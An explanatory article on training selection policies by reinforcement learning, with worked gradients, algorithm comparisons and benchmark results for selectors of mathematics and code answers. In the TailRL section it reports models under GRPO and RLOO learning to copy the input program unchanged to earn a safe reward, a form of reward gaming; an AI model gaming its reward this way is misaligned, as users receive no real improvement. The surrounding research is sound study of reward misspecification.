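# Training a policy by reinforcement learning to select among candidate outputs, and the risks of specifying its reward

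## What is a selection policy?

A selection policy is a rule or model that picks one output from a set of alternatives. Many AI systems answer a request in two steps. First, a model called the generator produces several candidate outputs, such as eight programs for the same programming task. The selection policy, or selector, then picks the candidate that the system will use, which is usually the only one the user sees.

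The candidates can come from several models or from one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so eight runs on the same request tend to give eight somewhat different answers. Selection among candidates also occurs outside language models. In *The Tail and the Judge*, a thesis on reinforcement learning, Ramasubramanian (2026) describes a planning program that simulates many sequences of actions and carries out the one that its learned model of the world scores highest.

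### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever maps a situation to an action, and a reward is a number that arrives after the action. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to raise its average reward. The policy tries actions without being given the right one in advance, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely.

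A selection policy receives a request and a set of candidate outputs, picks one candidate, and gets back a single number as its reward. This is simpler to learn than chess or robotics, where each action changes the situation for the next one. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, calls this kind of problem a contextual bandit. The reward depends on the context and a single action, and the action doesn't influence which context comes next. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the context is the web page a visitor is looking at, the action is the choice of an ad, and the reward is a click.

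Let x be the request and y₁ to y_N the candidates. The selector π chooses candidate yᵢ with probability π(i | x, y₁, …, y_N), and training searches for the π that maximizes the expected reward R(x, yᵢ).

R is the task reward, a number computed by a rule or model written for the task. It might be 1 if a program passes its tests, or if a visitor clicks an ad, and 0 otherwise. The intended objective is what the designers or users want from the choice, whether or not anything measures it. A shop that pays for an ad wants customers, and the click is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for them. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. Reward misspecification is any difference between the task reward and the intended objective. The training algorithm has access only to R, so it cannot detect such a difference.

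### Four kinds of selector

The simplest selector is a majority vote, also known as self-consistency. When candidates end in a short final answer, as in mathematics, the system chooses the most frequent answer. Voting fails when correct outputs rarely match character for character. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) notes that an exact vote over program text mostly falls back to a default candidate.

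A system can also use a verifier, a program or model that scores candidates. Examples include unit tests, simulators, and reward models, which are neural networks trained to grade answers. Drawing N candidates and choosing the one with the highest score is called best-of-N.

Another option is to put all the candidates into one prompt and ask a language model which is best. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) did this in *GenSelect* with numbered solutions to mathematics problems, requiring the model to end its comparison with the number of its choice. They argue that language models are better at comparing solutions than at grading one on its own, but that comparing in pairs is slow. A knockout among 64 candidates takes 63 comparisons over six rounds if the model compares two at a time, and five over two rounds if it compares up to sixteen.

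They tested several selectors on 256 competition problems, with 64 candidates per problem from QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model:

| Selector | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (average single attempt) | 60.0% |
| Scores from a separate reward model | 66.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| QwQ-32B grades each candidate alone | 69.1% |
| QwQ-32B names the best candidate | 72.1% |
| QwQ-32B names the best, eight times, then a vote | 73.4% |
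| Perfect chooser | 85.2% |

The reward model did worse than a plain vote. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to differences between its training data and the solutions it had to score.

None of these is a trained selector, meaning one that learned to choose by reinforcement learning. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained one by showing a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) numbered candidates and rewarding it for naming a correct one. They gave the untrained model the same prompt for comparison, so the two selectors differ only in their parameters. A best-of-N system with a reward model is not a trained selector in this sense, because the reward model has learned to score but the rule of taking the highest score is fixed. The distinction matters because most measurements of selection, including nearly all those below,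 concern fixed rules and prompted models.

### Choosing a candidate and writing a new answer

A selection policy chooses among the candidate outputs it is given and does not write new ones. A language model that reads the candidates can also write its own answer. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a model, AggLM, that is trained to adopt a correct candidate when the set contains one, and otherwise to repair or combine candidates into a new, correct answer.

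Accuracy alone does not show which of the two has happened. A model that gets the right answer after reading four wrong ones may have solved the problem again from scratch. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) separated these possibilities using a 4-billion-parameter model and 60 competition problems. Farmanfarmaian sorted sets of four candidates by how many were correct, then compared a vote, a new answer written after reading the candidates, and a new answer written without them.

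When all four candidates were wrong, any selector scored zero by definition. The model that read the candidates and wrote a new answer was right 15.5% of the time, but the same model scored 27.7% from the problem alone, so the 15.5% is not evidence of skilful recombination. With exactly one correct candidate, voting succeeded in only 15.6% of cases, because a lone correct answer can win only if all four answers differ and the tie-break favours it. The model's new answer was correct 67.2% of the time, and a perfect chooser would have scored 100%. With two or more correct candidates, the vote scored 96.0% and the written answer 88.7%, though the statistical test could not confirm that difference. The study did not test a trained selector. It covers one small model, and only about 20 problems decided the all-wrong comparison, so the percentages are weak evidence about other settings.

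Training a model to choose an answer can be more practical than training it to write one. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues note that a verifier can label every candidate as right or wrong before training starts, so the reward for any choice can be looked up. A newly written answer needs a new check each time, which can take considerable resources. They also cite earlier findings that models asked to synthesise an answer often just copy one of the candidates.

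### The ceiling

A selector can only pick from the candidates it is given, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems on which at least one of the N candidates is correct. Researchers call this ceiling pass@N or oracle accuracy. If each candidate were correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correct candidate would be 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.3 and N = 8, that is 94%.

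In practice, candidates are seldom independent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Hu found that all five candidates gave the same answer in 87.5% of cases. A perfect selection policy would have scored only three percentage points higher than always taking the first candidate.

Perfect selection among models can be far more accurate than any individual model. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) trained four networks together on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they updated only the network that was already doing best on it. The networks specialised, dividing the ten classes almost completely among themselves. On test pictures, the four networks were right 19.4%, 24.4%, 27.2% and 27.2% of the time, and averaging their outputs gave 28.4%. A selector that always picked the most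 accurate network for each picture would have scored 93.1%.

For comparison, four networks trained in the ordinary way on every picture scored about 77% each and 80.7% when averaged, and a perfect chooser among them would have scored 89.8%. Specialisation therefore raised the perfect chooser's score by about three points but made the individual and averaged scores much lower.

The 93% is a ceiling, not an accuracy the system could be expected to reach. Each network was reliable on only a few classes, so a selector would have to roughly classify the picture before it could pick the right network, and that is most of the original problem. In an extreme case, ten "networks" that each output a different fixed class, whatever the picture, would each score 10% on a balanced ten-class test but have a combined ceiling of 100%.

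Later work on such multi-output networks tried to add the missing way of choosing an output. Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning*, observed that when training updates only the winning output, the others get no signal about when they are irrelevant, and guesses about rare events end up over-represented. They gave each output a learned score that estimates the probability that it is among the best for the given input, and applied the method to locating sources of sound. The scores are learned through supervised training, where the right target is available for each example, rather than reinforcement learning.

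### Two ways to fail

Ramasubramanian writes that selection can fail "in exactly two ways". Either the set of candidates contains nothing worth choosing, or the judge that scores them is wrong where it matters.

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured both on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks with one attempt at each. When it made eight attempts per task, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and a selector built from prompted models reached 76.4%. No selector could have solved the remaining 21% from those attempts, and this one missed an available correct repair on 2.6%.

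Drawing more samples helps only when none of the candidates so far is good. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a small construction in which all but one of M possible actions are good, and the generator is equally likely to draw each one. Almost every candidate is good, but no number of draws reveals which action is bad. That information has to come from another source, such as running the code or checking a proof, though it can be weak. If a judge prefers the better of two candidates even slightly more often than chance, and its errors are independent from one try to the next, repeated comparisons make the final choice reliable.

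Hu's results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, show how much the quality of the judge matters. The selectors were again fixed rules and prompted models, with none trained for the task. Taking the first of five candidates solved 72.3% of the problems, and the ceiling was 84.1%. Choosing with the public tests that come with each problem solved 80.5%, while choosing with tests that a model had written itself solved 75.0%. The public tests agreed with the official verdict on 93% of candidates, and the self-written tests on 53%. A selector can also make results worse. In 2,888 selections, a prompted model from the same family as the generator replaced a wrong first candidate with a right one 199 times and a right one with a wrong one 98 times. With some faulty judges, adding candidates can make the real result worse.

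### A request with two readings

In all these examples a correct answer exists and somebody has written it down. Many requests are less settled. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, discuss a user who types "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" into a system that turns English into database queries. The budget may apply to both genres or to the thrillers alone. Each reading is an interpretation of the request, and each leads to a different query in SQL, the standard database language. In simplified form, the conditions are:

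- Both genres: `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20`
- Thrillers only: `genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20`

The queries differ only by a pair of brackets. SQL applies AND before OR, so without the brackets the budget condition applies only to the thrillers, and every horror film is returned. A horror film that cost 5 million therefore appears only in the list produced without brackets. The request comes from *AMBROSIA* (2024), a collection of ambiguous database questions. *AMBROSIA* calls this attachment ambiguity, which means it is unclear which part of the sentence a phrase belongs to.

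Suppose the generator has produced both queries and the verifier checks that a query runs without error. Both run, so both get the full score, which gives no reason to prefer either. A majority vote would pick whichever reading the generator writes more often. The right query is in the set, so the ceiling doesn't prevent a correct choice, but neither the queries nor the database contains any evidence of what the user meant.

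Looking at the results does not show which reading the user meant either. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the competing queries and compares their results. For "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", a request with the same structure, one reading returns two rows and the other six. The comparison shows that the choice matters, but the system still has to ask the user which reading is right. Saparina and Lapata observe that language models tend instead to commit to one interpretation without mentioning the other. A user who meant the other one then receives a plausible list of films and no hint that it answers a different question.

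## How is a selection policy trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a selector by making it more likely to choose candidates whose reward is above its current average. The calculation takes a few lines for a selector that gives each candidate a numerical score.

### The update for one request

A neural network reads the request and candidate i and produces a score sᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

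pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If candidate i earns the task reward rᵢ, the expected reward is J = Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ. Training needs the gradient of J, meaning how fast J changes when one score changes. Raising sᵢ slightly raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers each other probability pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives:

∂J/∂sᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)rᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ pᵢpⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

A candidate's score therefore rises if its reward is above the current average and falls if it is below. Suppose there are three candidates and only the first is correct, so that J = 0.2:

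| Candidate | Probability | Reward | Gradient | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | +0.16 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.291 |

The factor pᵢ slows learning when the selector rarely picks the right candidate. If the first candidate had started at a probability of 0.01, its gradient would have been 0.0099, about a sixteenth as large.

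The training algorithm passes these gradients back through the network to its parameters. Because all scores come from the same parameters, raising the score of one correct program also changes the scores of similar programs in other requests. This is how the selector can learn to choose well on requests outside its training data.

### Learning from one sampled choice

The formula uses the reward of every candidate, but REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, needs the reward of only one. The selector picks a candidate at random according to its probabilities and receives the reward R. In the version for this kind of problem in course notes from McGill University (2022), the chosen candidate's score changes by α(R − b)(1 − p), and every other candidate's score changes by −α(R − b)p. Here p is the probability of the candidate whose score is changing, α is the step size,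 and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far.

In the example above, take α = 1 and b = 0. With probability 0.2, the selector picks the first candidate, and the three scores change by 0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. Otherwise the reward is 0 and the scores don't change. The average changes are 0.16, −0.10 and −0.06, which equal the gradient.

Single updates are much noisier than their average, and subtracting a constant baseline b from every reward reduces the noise. The subtraction lowers rᵢ and J equally, so the gradient doesn't change. With b = 0.2, the variance of the first score's update falls from 0.102 to 0.058.

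### When the selector is a language model

A language model that compares candidates in words writes out its reasoning and ends with the number of its choice, rather than giving each candidate a score. The probability of choosing candidate i is the total probability of all the texts that end in i. There are far too many of these texts to add up their probabilities, so training has to sample them. Each update raises or lowers the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a sampled text. The reward depends only on the number at the end, so a poor comparison that happens to end in the right number gets the same credit as a good one.

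Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, gets its baseline by repetition. The selector answers the same prompt several times, and each answer receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the group:

Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The group is the selector's repeated attempts at one choice, not the candidates. If 4 of 16 attempts pick a correct candidate, each of those gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other 12 gets −0.58. The values are the same whether a wrong choice earns 0 or −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other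 answers to that prompt.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, modifies GRPO in several ways. One change is to clipping, which limits how far an update can move the model away from the version that produced the samples. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO raises the limit on increases to 28% so that rare tokens can gain probability faster, which keeps the sampled answers more varied.

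When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. DAPO therefore also discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this technique after DAPO's others raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points, though the model was writing solutions rather than selecting among them. DAPO remains a common starting point, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on it.

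Toshniwal and colleagues trained the small selector described earlier with DAPO, using 16 attempts per prompt for mathematics and 8 for code. Each prompt held up to 16 candidates, of which at least one and at most half were correct, so that the choice would affect the reward. If all the candidates are right, or all are wrong, every choice earns the same reward. The selector therefore never trains on a set with no correct candidate, and its prompt always requires it to give a candidate's number, so it gets no practice in rejecting a whole set.

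### Full and partial feedback

Toshniwal and colleagues labelled every candidate in advance, so the reward of each possible choice was known. With this full feedback, a selector that scores the candidates can use the exact gradient without sampling choices, but a language model that reasons before choosing must still sample its reasoning.

With partial feedback, the policy receives a reward only for the candidate it selects. For example, a website that shows a visitor one ad gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked another.

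*Introducing Deep Reinforcement Learning to NLU Ranking Tasks*, an undated Amazon paper by Yu, Su and Barut, studies how a voice assistant picks one interpretation of a spoken request. For "play a Madonna song", the correct interpretation is that the user intends to play music, with "Madonna" labeled as an artist. Separate models for music, shopping, weather and other areas each propose several interpretations, with scores for the area, the intention and the labels. A ranker combines the scores, and the assistant acts on one interpretation. The reward is +1 if the user seems satisfied and −1 otherwise, such as when the user stops a song as soon as it starts.

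Because feedback is partial, the selector has to explore by sometimes choosing a candidate that doesn't look best. Suppose hypothesis A satisfies users half the time and B satisfies them 80% of the time. If B fails on its first trial and the selector always takes the candidate with the best record, it may choose A from then on and never learn that B is better. A softmax selector explores automatically as long as no probability gets too close to zero, but some users then receive a candidate that the selector rates lower.

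Yu and colleagues tested their rankers by simulation on logged data. Their best REINFORCE ranker made 4.4% fewer errors on whole hypotheses, and 18% fewer on the intention alone, than the supervised production model. In this test, the "correct" hypothesis was whatever the production system had chosen when the user didn't object. The improvement therefore partly measures agreement with the existing system, and the test treats users as satisfied even if they merely tolerated a wrong song.

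### Predicting rewards instead

A value-based selector learns to predict the reward of each candidate rather than adjusting probabilities directly. Training usually minimizes the squared difference between predicted and observed reward. The selector takes the candidate with the highest prediction, but to explore, it can pick at random in a small fraction ε of cases, a rule called ε-greedy.

When choosing an output, a value-based selector looks like best-of-N with a reward model, but it is trained differently. It learns from the rewards of its own choices, while the reward model in an ordinary best-of-N system has learned from a separate set of graded examples.

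More accurate reward predictions do not always lead to better choices. If two candidates have true rewards of 1 and 0, predictions of 0.4 and 0.3 are poor but still lead to the right choice. If the true rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, predictions of 0.50 and 0.52 are close but lead to the wrong one. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE train directly on the outcome of the choice. The value-based approach has the advantage of estimating each candidate's reward separately, so a system can detect when even the best candidate has a low expected reward.

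Yu and colleagues compared both methods using two of their rankers, which computed scores with the same type of formula. One was trained by REINFORCE and the other by predicting rewards. On requests that had brought no sign of dissatisfaction, the REINFORCE ranker made 2.9% fewer errors than the production model, while the reward-predicting ranker made 5.2% more. When the researchers added the requests that had gone badly and made both rankers copy the recorded choices for the first 10,000 requests, both made about 2.5% fewer errors than the production model. The evidence does not show that either method is better in general.

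### Learning from logged choices

Companies often hold large records of past choices and cannot try out every new selector on real users. Those records reflect the habits of the old selector. Let β(a | x) be the probability that the old selector chose candidate a for request x, and π(a | x) the probability that the new one would. The importance-weighted estimate of the new selector's average reward over n logged choices is:

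V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σₜ [π(aₜ | xₜ) / β(aₜ | xₜ)] rₜ

An estimate of a new selector's average reward from an old selector's results gives more weight to choices the new selector would make more often. Say the old selector showed ad A in 90 of 100 cases and got 45 clicks, and showed ad B in the other 10 and got 8 clicks, for an average reward of 0.53. The new selector would show A 20% of the time and B 80%. Each click on A therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.222, and each click on B gets 0.8/0.1 = 8. The estimate is (45 × 0.222 + 8 × 8)/100 = 0.74, which is the average of the ads' click rates, 50% for A and 80% for B, weighted by how often the new selector would show each ad.

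The estimate is unreliable when the old selector rarely showed a particular candidate. With 7 clicks on B instead of 8, the estimate drops to 0.66. If the old selector never showed B, the log contains no clicks on B to reweight, and only exploration can supply them.

YouTube put this method into live use. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018; presented at a 2019 conference) describes a REINFORCE model that picks videos from a collection of millions. The model handles only one stage of selection, because its picks and those of many other recommenders go to a separate ranking model before users see anything. A recommended video that nobody clicks gets a reward of zero, and the rewards for other activity add up over 4 to 10 hours.

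The training data came from several earlier recommenders that had not recorded their probabilities. Chen and colleagues trained an additional output of the network to estimate these probabilities, β, from the logs, then multiplied each update by π/β. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) takes the same approach but multiplies the ratios over a series of recommendations.

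Chen and colleagues simulated training with and without the correction on ten items. Item 1 earned a reward of 1, item 2 a reward of 2, and so on up to 10, but the old selector favoured the low-numbered items. They found that uncorrected training converges to choosing each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log. The best item then gets a probability of only 4.5%, the same as the worst, and the average reward is 5.5, the same as from choosing uniformly at random. With the correction, the selector learned to choose item 10 every time.

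The effects on real users were small. Chen and colleagues gave 5% of users recommendations with some random variation. They drew these from videos the model already rated highly, because fully random picks could be inappropriate. A model trained partly on the resulting data raised viewing time by 0.07%. Adding the correction did not significantly change viewing time, but users watched 0.53% more videos, and the share of picks from outside the most frequently chosen videos nearly tripled. A further version accounts for a page showing several videos at once by no longer raising a video's probability once that video is likely to be on the page. This version increased viewing time by 0.85%.

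The production system capped the weights at about 20 so that a few rare clicks could not dominate training. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may then have overfitted to a few logged choices that earned a high reward by chance.

### Comparison with supervised training

With full feedback, a simpler option is to train the selector as a classifier, using the correct index as the label. Standard cross-entropy training maximizes the logarithm of the correct candidate's probability. In the example with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the gradient of this logarithm is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). The reward gradient was (0.16, −0.10, −0.06), which is the same vector multiplied by 0.2, the probability of the correct choice.

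For a single request with one correct candidate, both methods therefore push the scores in the same direction. They differ in how much weight each request gets. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a multiplier that depends on the probability p of a correct answer:

| p | Expected reward: 1 | GRPO: 1/√(p(1 − p)) | Cross-entropy: 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
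| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to requests the model gets wrong. GRPO does so to a lesser degree, and it also gives extra weight to requests the model almost always gets right. The difference can be decisive when the model rarely succeeds at the start. When Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, REINFORCE made no real progress even with many samples per image, while cross-entropy improved steadily. A selector with eight candidates has a much easier start, because a random choice is right at least one time in eight if any candidate is correct.

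When several candidates are correct, supervised training with a single label also lowers the probability of every correct candidate except the labelled one. A reward of 1 for each correct candidate avoids this.

The larger difference appears when some errors do more harm than others. Imagine a group of requests that the selector cannot tell apart. In 60% of them, program A is correct and program B does nothing. In the other 40%, B is correct and A deletes the user's files. A selector trained on the correct index learns to choose A, because A is correct more often. Suppose the reward is instead 1 for a correct program, 0 for a harmless failure and −10 for deleting files. The average reward is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 for choosing A and 0.4 for choosing B, so training on this reward favours B.

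The correct index contains no information about the penalties for different choices. A designer can add penalties to a supervised system, for instance by combining its predicted probabilities with a table of penalties before each choice, but that table then functions as a reward.

GRPO and DAPO can remove the same information. When the attempts in a group earn only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. In the example, A would get a positive advantage in 60% of requests and an equally large negative one in 40%, so training would favour A despite the −10. RLOO, a related method, also compares each attempt with the rest of its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it preserves the size of the gap. A designer who sets different penalties for different errors therefore has to check that the training algorithm preserves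 those differences.

### Training the generator for selection

So far the candidates have been fixed. *The Tail and the Judge*, the Carnegie Mellon thesis that divides selection failures into poor candidates and poor judges, proposes using reinforcement learning to train the generator to produce better sets of candidates. The selector is not trained and always picks the candidate with the highest reward.

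Ordinary training raises the generator's average reward, but best-of-N uses only the highest-scoring of N candidates. A generator that always scores 0.5 has a higher average than one that scores 1.0 in a tenth of its attempts and 0.4 in the rest, which averages 0.46. But when each produces eight candidates, the second generator's best output scores 0.74 on average, compared with 0.5 for the first.

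Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe a method called TailRL in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Let p(τ) be the probability that an output's reward exceeds a threshold τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward equals the integral of p(τ) over all thresholds. TailRL maximizes the integral of log p(τ) instead. As with cross-entropy, the logarithm weights each threshold's gradient by 1/p(τ), so a threshold that one output in a hundred exceeds gets a weight of 100. They prove that the resulting gradient is the sum of the best-of-k gradients for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each weighted by 1/k. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how many candidates the system will draw.

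TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the sampled outputs that exceed it. If four outputs have rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, all four share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, the top three share it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best output alone gets the rest. Their credits are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.65. Credit proportional to reward would give the best output 45% of the total instead of 65%.

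Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this on making slow C++ programs faster. An incorrect program received a reward of 0, and a correct one received a reward equal to its speed-up, so copying the input unchanged reliably earned 1. Before training, only 2.1% of the model's outputs were both correct and faster. Under GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the input. More than 98% of its programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast on average. However, a single attempt was less likely to be correct, so this generator is better suited to a system that can test its candidates than to one that uses the first output. Each method received the same amount of training, and TailRL was still improving when training ended.

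TailRL's advantage over GRPO and RLOO depends on good outputs being rare. In a maze task, TailRL learned from starting models that found a shortest path in 0.01% of attempts, while GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably. The differences narrowed when the starting model succeeded more often.

The 7.7-fold speed-up is for the best of 1,024 programs, so it assumes a judge that always finds that program. The second part of *The Tail and the Judge* addresses judges that make mistakes. It studies a planner that chooses among imagined action sequences. Such a planner tends to pick sequences whose outcomes its world model overestimates. The thesis trains the world model with a sharpness-aware method, which favours parameters for which the model's error stays low when they are changed slightly. This improved results in several control tasks without changing the planner.

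## What does training on the task reward gain?

In competition mathematics, reinforcement learning has made a small selector perform about as well as an untrained one roughly five times its size. Gains elsewhere are smaller, and some simple rules do about as well as a selector. Toshniwal and colleagues, who trained the 1.7-billion-parameter selector described earlier, measured the gain from training most directly.

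### A small selector for mathematics and code

They trained one version on mathematics and another on code. For mathematics, they took 37,000 problems that the base model, Qwen3-1.7B, solves in fewer than half of its attempts, and had the same model write the candidates. They labelled the answers with a program that compares mathematical expressions, and the code with unit tests.

In the tests, each selector chose among eight candidates. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, with 30 problems in each test set. These are the percentages solved when Qwen3-1.7B wrote the candidates:

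| Method | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT25 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| Untrained selector, 1.7B | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| Untrained selector, 8B | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Selector trained on mathematics, 1.7B | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Selector trained on code, 1.7B | 57.1 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
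| Ceiling | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

On AIME25, training raised the selector's score by 16 points, but the trained selector beat the best simple rule by only 1.6 points, or half a problem. That rule was a majority vote, which needs no training and scored 52.6%. On HMMT25, the vote did no better than a single sample. The trained selector beat both by 11 points but remained 17 points below the ceiling.

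The untrained 1.7B selector barely did better than taking a single sample. Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that such a small model has overfitted to writing solutions and doesn't generalise to the instruction to compare them. If so, part of the gain comes from learning to do the task at all, rather than from better judgement. The 8B model selected well with the same prompt and no training, so the main benefit of training here is a selector that takes less compute to run.

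Larger models also select well without being trained to do so. In the earlier GenSelect experiments, Toshniwal and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-0528, a large reasoning model, choose among its own solutions. It solved 87.1% of the competition problems, compared with 84.0% for a vote. Replacing half the solutions with rounds of selection helped only when enough candidates remained. Eight solutions plus eight rounds of selection beat a vote among sixteen solutions by 85.9% to 84.4%, but four plus four did slightly worse than a vote among eight. Neither study trained a selector of that size, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning would add.

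The small mathematics selector also worked on candidates from stronger models, although it had trained only on those from Qwen3-1.7B. With candidates from Qwen3-8B, it scored 78.3% on AIME25, compared with 76.7% for the vote, and 56.3% on HMMT25, compared with 50.0%. Only 56.7% of the HMMT25 problems had a correct candidate, so the selector found one almost every time it could. The base model solves 25% of these problems on its own. Recognising a correct solution was evidently much easier for the model than producing one, though some of its success may come from counting matching answers.

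Training the selector gained less on code than on mathematics. The code selector closed 28% of the gap between a single sample's score and the ceiling, while the mathematics selector closed 74% on AIME25 and 40% on HMMT25. With programs from Qwen3-8B, the code selector added only 0.7 points to a single sample's score of 55.8%, where the ceiling was 67.0%.

Toshniwal and colleagues give two reasons. Unit tests produce less reliable labels, because a buggy program can pass a short test suite and a correct one can fail because of a formatting problem. Judging a program is also harder, since the selector has to consider unusual inputs and running time as well as the basic method.

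The results across subjects are consistent with noisy labels. On programs from Qwen3-4B, the selector trained on mathematics scored 53.4% and the one trained on code scored 52.7%. Training on code also helped less with mathematics than training on mathematics helped with code. But the two training runs differed in more than their labels. For example, the mathematics run used twice as many attempts per prompt.

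### A model that may write its own answer

AggLM, the model from *The Majority is not always right*, also starts from Qwen3-1.7B, but it can write a new answer instead of choosing a candidate. It was trained with GRPO and received a reward of 1 when its final answer matched the known one. On AIME25, with eight candidates per problem, AggLM scored 50.0%, compared with 45.9% for majority voting and 35.7% for a single sample. Best-of-N scored about 40%, whether its reward model had 7 billion or 72 billion parameters. On the other three competitions, AggLM beat majority voting by 2.8 to 5.4 points.

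These scores don't show whether choosing or writing works better, because the two studies sampled different candidates. Voting alone scored 52.6% on AIME25 in one study and 45.9% in the other.

Untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 44.9% when asked to write a final answer from the candidates, nine points above a single sample. Asking the same model to name the best candidate had gained almost nothing. The difference supports the suspicion that the small model's difficulty was with the selection format.

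Training the generator on the problems used to train AggLM raised its single-sample score only from 35.7% to 37.2%, so more practice at mathematics does not explain AggLM's gain.

AggLM can score higher than any selector could with the same candidates. In one test on HMMT24, it read eight candidates per problem from Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning switched off. At least one candidate was correct on only 16.1% of problems, but AggLM scored 17.0%. With long reasoning switched on, however, the base model solves 22.5% of these problems in a single attempt. Reading poor candidates therefore gave a worse result than answering without them, as in Farmanfarmaian's experiment.

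Running AggLM takes little compute compared with drawing more candidates. On AIME25 it generated about 3,200 tokens per answer, not counting the candidates it has to read, while one candidate solution took about 10,600. On three of the four competitions, AggLM with eight candidates beat a vote among sixteen.

### The mix of easy and hard training sets

AggLM's result depended heavily on which candidate sets it trained on. The researchers called a set hard if its most common answer was wrong, and easy otherwise. They kept every hard set and varied the number of easy ones:

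| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 46.1 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 68.9 | 48.7 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| 270 (all of them) | 66.2 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 28.9 |
| No training | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |

The reward was the same in every run, but training raised the AIME25 score by anywhere from 1.2 to 5.1 points. On hard sets the model seldom finds the right answer, and it learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt fails. The most common answer in these sets is also always wrong, so a model could raise its reward by learning to avoid the most common answer, which would hurt it on ordinary problems. That may be why training on hard sets alone left the model below its untrained score on HMMT24.

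With all the easy sets included, repeating the most common answer is correct 73% of the time, so the model can gain less reward by learning anything more. A few easy sets were enough to avoid the problems of training only on hard sets, and results were similar with between 5 and 50 easy sets per 100 hard ones.

AggLM gained most over voting when the candidates were split among many answers, and did about as well as the vote when most candidates agreed. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an untrained method that combines the reasoning of several candidates. When the leading answers tied, this method's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points higher than a vote's (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 16.9). Ties were only 5% of cases, and the method made no measurable difference in the rest.

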